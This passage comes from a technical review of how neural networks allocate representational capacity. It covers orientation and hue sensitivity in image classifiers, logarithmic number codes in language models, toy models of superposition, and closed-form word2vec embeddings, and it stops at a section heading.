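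With the same frequencies, a population that minimises squared error would not obey Weber's law. Its internal scale would follow the square root of s, and its thresholds would grow only as s^(1/4).

### Orientation and hue in image networks

*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested the forecast on three networks trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG16 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image. The third network was a vision transformer, which works largely without such filters.

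The researchers showed each network striped patches at different angles θ and measured the sensitivity of each layer as

D(θ) = Σ (∂yᵢ/∂θ)²,

where yᵢ is the activity of unit i. This would equal Fisher information if every unit had independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, which are the most common orientations in photographs and the ones people discriminate best. The pattern was stronger in deeper layers. It was absent from untrained networks, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the trained weights.

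To find out whether the photographs caused the pattern, Benjamin and colleagues rotated them all by 45 degrees and retrained the convolutional networks. The networks became more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to horizontal and vertical. However, some of the original preference for horizontal and vertical remained, even though these were no longer the most common orientations.

The researchers traced this remainder to the architecture. Many image networks use pooling, in which a unit summarises the activity in a small window of the layer below. Overlapping windows, like those in AlexNet, sample a rectangular grid in a way that favours its two axes. A forecast based only on image statistics would not account for this bias.

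Hue provides a cleaner test, because a rectangular grid should not favour one colour over another. ResNet18's sensitivity to hue followed the frequency of hues in ImageNet and peaked at roughly the same hues as human sensitivity. A new network trained on images with every pixel's hue shifted by 90 degrees around the colour wheel showed a corresponding shift in sensitivity.

This is good evidence that input frequencies affect sensitivity, because the researchers changed the frequencies and observed the result. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because they compared only the general shape of two curves, which doesn't show whether sensitivity rises with p² or with a smaller power. They also trained only one network per condition, and the cost kept them from retraining the transformer.

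### How gradient descent favours common features

Efficient coding attributes the pattern to a shortage of capacity, but it isn't obvious that these networks are short of capacity. They have no internal noise when tested, their hidden layers contain more units than the image has pixels, and similar networks can memorise millions of random examples. Benjamin and colleagues therefore proposed that the pattern comes from gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces error fastest.

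Their simplest example is a linear network that learns to copy images. Its output is WX, where X is the image and W is a matrix of weights. The exact solution is the identity matrix, which returns every image unchanged and is equally sensitive to every component. The network can represent this solution, so any uneven sensitivity must come from learning.

The weights start close to zero, which makes the network insensitive to everything. As training begins, W lines up with the principal components of the images, which are the directions of greatest variance. The network's response to component i then depends on a single number, σᵢ, which starts near 0 and must reach 1. Its sensitivity to the component is σᵢ². In a network with L layers, σᵢ grows at the rate

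dσᵢ/dt = L λᵢ σᵢ^(2(L−1)/L) (1 − σᵢ).

Benjamin and colleagues describe λᵢ as the component's standard deviation, although their definition makes it the variance. Larger components grow faster in either case. For a single layer that starts from zero, the solution is σᵢ = 1 − e^(−λᵢt). The table gives the resulting sensitivities for three components with variances of 16, 4 and 1, the same ones used in the reverse water-filling example.

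| Training time | Variance 16 | Variance 4 | Variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The components appear in the same order as in reverse water-filling. Someone who examined the network at time 0.25 might conclude that it lacked the capacity for the smallest component, when in fact it had not finished learning.

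With more layers, growth also depends on the current value of σᵢ, so each component stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out these dynamics for deep linear networks in 2013. Benjamin and colleagues used them to explain why sensitivity follows input statistics.

A feature present in a share p of images has a variance of p(1 − p), so the variance of a rare feature nearly equals its frequency. But variance falls again for very common features, so a feature present in 99% of images has the same variance as one present in 1%. Under efficient coding theory, too, a system should devote few resources to a feature that is almost always present.

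Networks trained to predict labels learn a feature only if it also helps them predict the labels. Linear networks learn a feature faster if it has a higher variance and a stronger correlation with the labels, and they don't learn a frequent feature that is unrelated to the task. Benjamin and colleagues separated frequency from usefulness by training a small nonlinear network to classify the angle of stripes. They made some angles more common but added noise to those angles' labels, so that the dataset as a whole contained the same amount of information about each label. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles.

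The mathematics covers only linear networks. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot identify exactly which features a nonlinear network will learn first.

### Separating learning from scarce capacity

Unlimited training should separate the two explanations, because a bias caused by learning should fade while one caused by scarce capacity should remain. In the copying network, every sensitivity eventually reaches 1, so the bias disappears. But if that network had only two hidden units, it could pass on only two components. At best, it would keep those with variances of 16 and 4 and lose the third, however long it trained.

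The ImageNet results do not settle the question, because Benjamin and colleagues retrained their networks for only the standard 90 passes through the photographs. They also point out that learning about some features may slow down once other features are enough to do the task. A bias could then last for a very long time in a network with ample spare capacity.

Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025) note in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* that the bias flattens once a network without a bottleneck has fully converged. Their own network has a bottleneck that compresses 1,024-pixel images into five numbers. They trained it on striped patches in which orientations near horizontal and vertical were more common, and its Fisher information peaked at those orientations. Limited capacity could produce these peaks, but so could incomplete learning.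 They trained the network for 20,000 steps, and only a comparison with longer training could show whether the peaks last.

Even a lasting bias would not prove that capacity is scarce. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes networks trained to report two independent features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the follow-up paper *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer's activity and the hard one for only about 5%.

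Part of the gap arose because networks learn the easy feature first, and its share of the variance keeps growing long after they have learned it. When the researchers taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. The rest arose because a network can compute the hard feature in many ways, representing various combinations of the four digits on the way to the answer. Researchers miss these combinations if they look only for the answer. The gap disappeared when the researchers both taught the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four digits.

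Rare features also accounted for less of the variance in network activity than common features of equal difficulty, even though the networks computed both perfectly. The measure partly explains this, because a feature present in 10% of inputs has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one present in half of them. The rarer feature would therefore account for less of the variance even if the network responded to both equally strongly.

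Lampinen and colleagues found that making networks wider had little effect on the gap between easy and hard features, which suggests that the gap comes from learning rather than from a shortage of units. Their results also show how hard it would be to forecast a particular network's biases. When the task was to report an object's colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which add shortcuts between layers, represented shape most strongly, although they still learned colour most easily. In a different task with three objects per image, the ResNets favoured colour and texture.

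### Weber's law in language models

Researchers can use numbers to test the forecast on language models, because small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found that the distances between number representations in language models follow a roughly logarithmic scale. Other researchers had described these representations as linear, or as separate circular codes for each digit.

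*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compares the geometry of language models' magnitude representations with the models' behaviour. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama without instruction training as further comparisons.

To measure the geometry, Cacioli placed each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five sentences, averaged the network's internal activity for each number over its sentences, and computed the distances between the averages for all 325 pairs. Cacioli then tested whether these distances followed the differences between the numbers themselves, their logarithms, or their values raised to some power β. A β of 1 means a linear scale, and a β close to 0 means a logarithmic one.

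The logarithmic scale matched the measured distances better than the linear one in every layer of the second half of both main models. In the best layers of Llama, its rank correlation with those distances was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear scale. The fitted β was about 0.01. Results were similar for durations and physical distances, and for numbers in Qwen.

The models' behaviour was much less uniform. Cacioli asked them to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Under Weber's law, accuracy should depend on the ratio between the quantities. The table gives each model's accuracy and its Weber fraction, which is the relative difference it needs to tell two quantities apart. Human Weber fractions are usually between 0.10 and 0.25.

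| Model | Logarithmic geometry | Accuracy | Accuracy depends on ratio | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Yes | 78.5% | Yes | 0.20 |
| Qwen | Yes | 83.9% | Yes | 0.18 |
| Mistral | Yes | 74.8% | No, the absolute difference fits better | 0.53 |

The Weber fractions are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen. Mistral was no better than chance at comparing numbers written in digits, such as 47 and 83, apparently because it chose answers by position. The version of Llama without instruction training had the same geometry as the instruction-trained version but could not do the comparison task.

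Llama and Mistral also performed at chance when they compared durations or physical distances, despite their logarithmic geometry. Mixed units may be the cause, since the models represented equal quantities in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", as less similar than different quantities in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not.

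The layers with the clearest geometry may not be the ones that most affect behaviour. Cacioli shifted Llama's activity along the direction that encodes magnitude. In layer 5, where the geometry was weak, this changed the model's answers about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. In layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2.

The geometry of the number representations matches efficient coding only loosely. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in a public collection of web text and found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n^(−0.77). Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/n to predict a logarithmic code. Under Ganguli and Simoncelli's formula, however, the code that maximises information for this distribution follows n^0.23. That code would use 18% of its scale for the numbers from 1 to 10, compared with 33% for a logarithmic code.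 The models are therefore more compressed than the formula predicts, and the mismatch would be larger for a code that minimises squared error. Cacioli also did not train models on text with altered number frequencies, so the study lacks the causal evidence that Benjamin and colleagues obtained by shifting hues.

### Noise and context

Thresholds depend on noise as well as spacing. When animals estimate a magnitude, their estimates vary in proportion to its size. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), Cacioli tested whether Llama and Mistral share this property, using the spread of each number's activity across the five sentences as a stand-in for noise. The spread shrank slightly as the numbers grew, and Cacioli concluded that the models reproduce the geometry of biological number systems but not their noise.

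This weakens the forecast less than it might seem to, because constant noise on a logarithmic scale already produces Weber's law. On that scale, 10 and 12 are as far apart as 100 and 120, so the noise blurs both pairs equally. Along the direction that encodes magnitude, the spread fell as roughly n^(−0.1) to n^(−0.2). Combined with logarithmic spacing, this would make thresholds grow as about n^0.8 to n^0.9, close to Weber's law. But the most common numbers had the widest spread, probably because they occur in the most varied contexts. This counts against the forecast that their representations should be the most precise.

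Language models also represent quantities that the text never mentions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They found ten features that respond to different ranges of the number of characters since the last line break. The ranges widen as the count rises, so the model distinguishes large counts less finely. Efficient coding predicts an effect in this direction, because small counts are more common than large ones, as every long line passes through them.

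The clear logarithmic scale may depend on controlled prompts. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) grouped numbers from ordinary web text by order of magnitude. In two Gemma models and one Qwen model, the average representations of these groups varied along four or five main directions and showed no clear order. By contrast, a single direction captured most of the variation in representations of a table's column number.

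*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports a similar contrast within one model. A linear readout of Mistral's activity accounted for over 99.8% of the variance in the logarithms of numbers in artificial comparison prompts, but only 51% for numbers in scientific papers, where they have many different roles.

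## Toy networks with more features than dimensions

The experiments on orientation, hue and number measured how finely a network represents one property. A language model has to represent many properties at once in layers with at most a few thousand dimensions, and some properties may get no space. Researchers have studied this competition for space in toy networks, where they know every feature and can measure how much space it gets. Many of these networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition.

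### A network with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of n features through a narrow layer and then recover it. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h has only m numbers and m is smaller than n. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Training minimises the average of

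Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature i.

This setup has the four things an efficient coding prediction needs. The sparsity gives the input statistics, the m dimensions are the limited resource, the importances define the error measure, and gradient descent finds the code.

A trained network can treat a feature in three ways. It may drop the feature, so that wᵢ is close to zero and the output is the feature's average. It may give the feature its own dimension, at right angles to every other feature. Or it may store the feature in a direction that overlaps with others, which causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readouts of the others change.

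Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features of steadily decreasing importance and 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, the 5 most important got their own dimensions and the network dropped the rest. A version without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network stored more than 5 features when they were sparser. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did too as sparsity increased.

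The way a network arranges its features can change abruptly. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. If one of them becomes rarer, the others move towards it and it gets less space. At a certain point the network stops representing it and arranges the other four as two pairs of opposites.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be calculated by hand. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores both in the single number h = f₁ − f₂ and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

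| f₁ | f₂ | h | Readout of f₁ | Readout of f₂ | Share of inputs if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The readout fails only when both features are active, which happens on 1% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.01 for each feature, or 0.02 in total. If the network instead used the dimension only for f₁ and always output the average of f₂, the total error would be 0.09.

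With a linear readout, this code is no better than dropping one feature. Each feature contributes half of the variance of h, so the best linear estimate of either one leaves half of its variance unexplained, however rare the features are. At p = 0.1, the total error is 0.09, the same as for dropping one feature. The ReLU readout leaves only 11% of each feature's variance unexplained at p = 0.1, and less as p falls.

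Whether sharing is best also depends on how important each feature is. If f₁ has importance 1, f₂ has importance I, and p = 0.1, the loss is 0.01(1 + I) from sharing, 0.09I from dropping f₂, and 0.09 from dropping f₁. Of these three codes, dropping f₂ is best if I is below 1/8, dropping f₁ is best if I is above 8, and sharing is best in between. At p = 0.01, the range for sharing widens to between 1/98 and 98. If p is above 1/3, sharing is never best.

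Elhage and colleagues found the same three regions, with sharp boundaries between them, when they trained networks with two features and one dimension. In these networks, a feature's frequency and importance are enough to predict whether the network will represent it. But whether a feature counts as represented still depends on the test. A linear readout would find f₂ only half represented, even though the network recovers it almost every time.

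### Dividing up capacity

To measure how much space a feature gets, researchers use its capacity,

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction and ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ measures its overlap with feature j. The sum includes the feature itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and each feature in a pair of opposites has 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Three features at 120-degree angles in a plane have ⅔ each, and the five in a pentagon have ⅖. The capacities in a layer can never add up to more than its number of dimensions.

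*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) derives a rule for the best allocation of capacity among features. At the optimum, all features with a capacity between 0 and 1 have the same marginal benefit, meaning that a little more capacity would reduce the error equally for each. Otherwise, moving capacity to the features that benefit more would improve the code. A feature with a capacity of 1 can have a higher marginal benefit because it cannot receive more, and a dropped feature can have a lower one.

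They solved this exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of the squares of its features, which are independent and have equal variance. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The answer also depends on the kurtosis k, which is high when most of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is zero except on a share p of inputs, where it is plus or minus a fixed amount with equal probability, has a kurtosis of 1/p. If k is above 3, the best capacity is

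Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1, where λ is set so that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. If k is 3 or less, the most important features get a full dimension each and the others get nothing. The table applies this to three features with importances of 16, 4 and 1.

| Dimensions | How often each feature is active | Capacity, importance 16 | Capacity, importance 4 | Capacity, importance 1 |
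|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 1 input in 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 in 11 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 in 101 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 2 | At least 1 in 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 11 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 in 101 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The rule resembles reverse water-filling in that features below a threshold get no capacity, and features are added in order of importance as total capacity grows. But a feature can use at most one dimension, while a Gaussian component can always use more bits. Each extra bit also helps a Gaussian component less than the one before, whereas a frequently active feature benefits more from extra capacity the more it already has, so it gets either a full dimension or nothing.

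The two budgets also measure different things. Shi and colleagues point out that we can't calculate a limit on how much information a layer can hold from its width unless we also know how precise its activity is. Capacity describes the angles between directions, and a feature with a capacity of ½ doesn't have half as many bits as one with a capacity of 1.

The arrangement also depends on the type of network. In Scherlis and colleagues' network, the features that share space all overlap in one large group, whereas in Elhage and colleagues' networks, features often split into small groups, such as pairs and triangles, that do not interfere with one another.

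### Superposition as compression

Coding theory can also predict how many features should fit into a layer. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, assume that an active feature carries H bits and that a dimension can carry H bits too. If each feature is active on a share p of inputs, an ideal code needs pH bits for its value, plus the entropy of whether it is active. Dividing by H gives the number of dimensions per feature:

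p + (1/H)(−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)).

For p = 0.1 and H = 16, the formula gives about 0.13, so 30 dimensions could hold about 230 features. When H is large, it reduces to p.

Marshall and Kirchner compared this prediction with the published results of Elhage and colleagues, who trained networks on equally important features at many levels of sparsity. The fit was good except at certain plateaus, particularly the one at half a dimension per feature, where networks keep using pairs of opposite directions even though a denser code exists. So efficient coding comes close to predicting how many features the networks represent, but it could not have predicted which ones, because all the features in this experiment were statistically identical.

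Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure the degree of superposition in a layer. They use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the layer's activity as a sum of learned directions and calculate each direction's share of the total activity. They then convert the entropy of these shares into an effective number of features. Four directions with equal shares count as 4 features, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. The degree of superposition is the effective number of features divided by the number of neurons, and a value above 1 means the layer compresses its features with some loss.

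In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value. When networks were trained to resist adversarial attacks (small input changes designed to cause errors), the effective number of features rose if the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, and fell if the task was complex or capacity was tight. The increase contradicts some researchers' expectation that such training would reduce superposition. The measure depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the features, which nobody can check directly in an ordinary network.

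### Weak and strong superposition

Real-world features differ greatly in how often they occur. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, gave a toy network 1,000 features whose frequencies fall with rank i as 1/i^α, where a larger α means a steeper fall. They varied the network's width m from 10 to 100 dimensions, and also varied weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In some runs they reversed it, so it pushed the length of every feature's vector towards 1.

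Strong weight decay produced weak superposition, in which a network with m dimensions represents roughly the m most frequent features and drops the rest. The error is then proportional to the combined frequency of the dropped features. Little or negative weight decay produced strong superposition, in which the network represents essentially all the features. Errors then came from interference between feature vectors, whose directions had an average squared overlap of about 1/m. More frequent features still tended to have longer vectors.

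When α = 1, which is close to the distribution of words in text, doubling the width from 50 to 100 dimensions in the weak case reduces the share of feature occurrences the network misses from about 40% to about 31%. In the strong case, the error shrinks roughly as 1/m when frequencies are fairly even, so doubling the width roughly halves it. When frequencies fall more steeply, the error depends on them, as in the weak case, and can shrink faster than 1/m.

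These results limit predictions of which features a network represents. In weak superposition, a feature's frequency rank and the network's width determine whether the network represents it. In strong superposition, the network represents nearly every feature, so it is more useful to predict how accurately the network can recover each one. The same data and width can lead to either regime, depending on a training setting unrelated to the statistics of the world.

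Liu and colleagues argue that language models are in strong superposition. They examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters and treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as one feature. In the matrix that turns a model's final activity into predictions, every token had its own direction, and the squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), close to the toy network's 1/m.

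The match is suggestive, but tokens are the only features we can identify in advance, and the overlap measurements cover only the output matrix. Wider models are usually also deeper, which could explain some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues did not study why language models would end up in this regime.

Features can share a neuron even when the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which this happened because random starting weights had put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there.

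### Features that occur together

Most of these calculations assume independent features, but real features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested simple correlations and found that their networks put correlated features at right angles when there was enough room, and side by side when there was less. When there was very little room, a network merged two correlated features into one direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

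In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used correlations from real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, after they removed very common words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage, and the network had to recover the list from a narrow layer.

Interference can help when features are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passages, so the network represents them with similar directions, and "December" strengthens the readout of "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel out. The ReLU removes many of the remaining false positives.

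This explains two patterns seen in language models. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears with December and February more often than with August. Principal component analysis finds the circle in the word counts themselves, without any network. For the months, this part of the code amounts to keeping the directions of greatest variance, as reverse water-filling does for correlated inputs.

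Width and weight decay affected the result here as well. Clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but adding weight decay at 800 brought them back. Overlapping directions based on correlations need smaller weights than separate directions for every word, so weight decay favours them. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, where features were independent and overlap between them gave no benefit, weight decay made the network drop features instead. As width increased, the directions for the months moved to right angles with one another, while the Roman numerals from I to X kept an ordered structure.

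Frequency also affected whether a linear readout was enough to recover a word. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to the required accuracy, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The network could reproduce some words mainly because of their context. It could hardly reproduce "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but it did much better in real passages, where related words such as the band members' surnames helped. Whether this network has a feature for the Beatles depends on which of these tests we use.

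Similar shapes can arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, using data in which every pair of numbers occurred equally often. The network still arranged the numbers in a circle, because it used sines and cosines to add them. A network's geometry can therefore come from the statistics of its inputs or from the calculation it performs, and an efficient coding prediction that ignores the task would miss geometry that comes from the calculation.

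### How wide a layer must be

Mathematicians can derive limits on how many features a layer can hold, whatever the training procedure. These limits depend on k, the number of features active at once, and on how the next stage reads the features.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguished storing features as directions in a layer from linear accessibility, meaning that a fixed linear readout can recover each feature. If the readout must work for every combination of k active features out of n, the layer's width has to grow almost as fast as the square of k. A nonlinear method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the layer's activity needs a width that grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

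| Readout | Inputs on which it must work | Sufficient width, apart from constants |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear readout | Every combination of k active features | k² log n |
| Fixed linear readout, random directions | A given combination, with high probability | k log n |
| Search for the sparsest explanation | Every combination of k active features | k log(n/k) |

Adding a ReLU and a constant to the linear readout barely changes the first result. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU made a large difference, because that code fails when both features are active and Garg and colleagues require a readout that never fails.

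The second row comes from Vompa's *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), which allows rare failures. Suppose that 20 out of a million features are active, there is no noise, and the readout may be off by up to 0.5. Vompa's formula then gives a width of about 3,060 dimensions for a failure rate of at most 1%. Doubling the number of active features doubles this width, but roughly quadruples the width needed for the worst-case guarantee. The result assumes that the features' directions are random and independent of which features are active. This assumption does not hold for Prieto and colleagues' word networks.

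In all three rows, the total number of features matters only through its logarithm, so a layer a few thousand dimensions wide could store far more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once. These limits therefore do little to narrow down which features a network will have.

Computing new features takes a much wider network than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute whether both features in each of many pairs are active. If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store n such answers in a width proportional to log n. But if a network design of fixed depth and precision must be able to learn to compute any such list of n answers, it needs a width of at least about √n. For a million answers, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and the square root is 1,000. A network built for one particular list may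 need less width.

This suggests that computation could restrict a network's features more than storage does. However, Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random networks already make every such pairwise combination readable with a linear map. Finding a combination in a trained network's activity is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it or uses it.

As in Park and Pillow's example with three codes, the error measure can determine whether a network drops a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. When training minimised squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, the network handled all 100 about equally well, using 5 to 7 neurons for each. The higher exponent favours small errors on every feature over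 ignoring some features completely.

### The supplied list of features

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the features before training began. Elhage and colleagues generated them at random because they could not know the true features of real data, and set their importances by hand. Liu and colleagues used tokens as the features for language models, and Prieto and colleagues used a list of words. A network can merge the chosen features, as it does when two correlated features collapse into one direction, but it can only work with features from the chosen set.

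To apply the same calculations to a language model, we would need a list of its candidate features, along with how often each occurs, which ones occur together and how much each matters for predicting text. Researchers try to recover such lists from trained models, but by then the model has already learned its features, so the list can't be used to forecast them. When the training conditions are known, the toy networks predict well how a network will allocate its limited dimensions among a given set of features, but they don't predict which features will be in that set.

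## Word embeddings predicted from co-occurrence counts

By contrast, researchers can calculate the features of word embeddings from raw text before training anything. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. The simplest embedding methods learn only from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other.

### How word2vec learns

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, the best-known method, in 2013. It gives every word a small random vector and moves a window through the text. When two words appear in the same window, it raises the inner product of their vectors, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. It also draws pairs of words at random and lowers their inner products. Words that appear together more often than chance end up with vectors that point in similar directions.

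Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out the ideal result in 2014. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the inner product for words i and j should equal their pointwise mutual information,

PMI = ln(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words appear together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. PMI is zero for words that are independent of each other. Its average over all pairs, weighted by Pᵢⱼ, is the mutual information between neighbouring words.

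A real model might have 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, so it cannot match every pair. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what it keeps. They replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler approximation and weighted the word pairs so that very frequent ones don't dominate. Training then minimises

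‖WWᵀ − M*‖²,

where row i of W is the vector for word i, and

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

M* measures how far a pair departs from chance. It stays close to PMI for moderate departures but can't go beyond −2 or 2.

| How often two words appear together | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | −2 |
| Half as often as chance | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| As often as chance | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.69 | 0.67 |
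| Ten times as often | 2.30 | 1.64 |

### The largest patterns come first

The best W comes from the eigenvectors of M*. Each eigenvector contains a score for every word, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much of the pattern in M* those scores capture. A model with d dimensions uses the eigenvectors with the d largest positive eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is its score multiplied by √λ. Rotating all the word vectors together gives an equally good W and doesn't change the distances between words.

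This rule works like principal component analysis, which keeps the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix that have the largest eigenvalues, or variances. Here M* takes the place of the covariance matrix. Leaving out a component adds λ² to the error, so a model with too few dimensions should leave out the smallest components. As in reverse water-filling, a small model's features are a subset of a larger model's. But here dimensions are limited rather than bits, so the model stores each component in full or not at all. Gradient descent also learns the components one at a time, largest first, as it does in linear networks that copy images.

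A component's eigenvalue depends heavily on how many words take part in it. Suppose the words in a group all have an entry of 0.5 with one another and with themselves, and 0 with every other word. A group of 10 words then has an eigenvalue of 5, and a group of 200 has one of 100. We should therefore expect broad topics to come before distinctions that affect only a few words.

Karkada and colleagues found this when they trained word2vec on two billion words of Wikipedia. The words closest to the model's first component were names such as Jones and Scott, which suggests biography. The second component concerned government, the third geography, and the eleventh warfare. By the hundredth, the closest words included "northern", "worker" and "laid", and the component no longer had a clear meaning.

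They also compared the methods on analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Accuracy was 68.0% for word2vec, 66.3% for vectors calculated directly from M*, and only 8.4% for vectors calculated in the same way from PMI. PMI falls without limit for pairs that rarely appear together, so a method that minimises squared error uses most of its dimensions to fit those pairs. The M* and PMI calculations used the same counts and number of dimensions, and differed only in the scale of the errors.

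The calculation took about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card. It needed no trained network, so it is a forecast of the features word2vec will learn, though it relies on approximations. Real word2vec training mixes the components slightly, and the theory covers models with one vector per word, while word2vec normally learns two.

### Why analogies work

Word embeddings can solve analogies by adding and subtracting vectors, so that king − man + woman is close to queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a model in which each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. Each attribute independently multiplies the probability that two words appear together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a logarithm, so it turns these products into sums, and each attribute contributes its own eigenvector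 to the PMI matrix.

Suppose royalty shifts a word by ±0.8 along one component and gender shifts it by ±0.5 along another. King is then (0.8, 0.5), man is (−0.8, 0.5) and woman is (−0.8, −0.5). King − man + woman gives (0.8, −0.5), which is the vector for queen. A model with only one dimension would represent royalty, because royalty has the larger effect on co-occurrence, so king and queen would have the same vector.

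The model also explains an odd 2020 finding by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos that analogies still work when every sentence containing a relevant pair, such as king and queen, is removed from the text. With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the matrix, only 256 of which are for pairs that differ in gender alone. All the other entries still carry information about gender, so deleting those 256 hardly changes the eigenvectors. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the corresponding entries from Wikipedia's co-occurrence matrix, accuracy fell only slightly.

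Real attributes are more complicated. Some are nested (every dog is an animal), and a word like "bank" has several meanings with different attributes.

### Why the months form a circle

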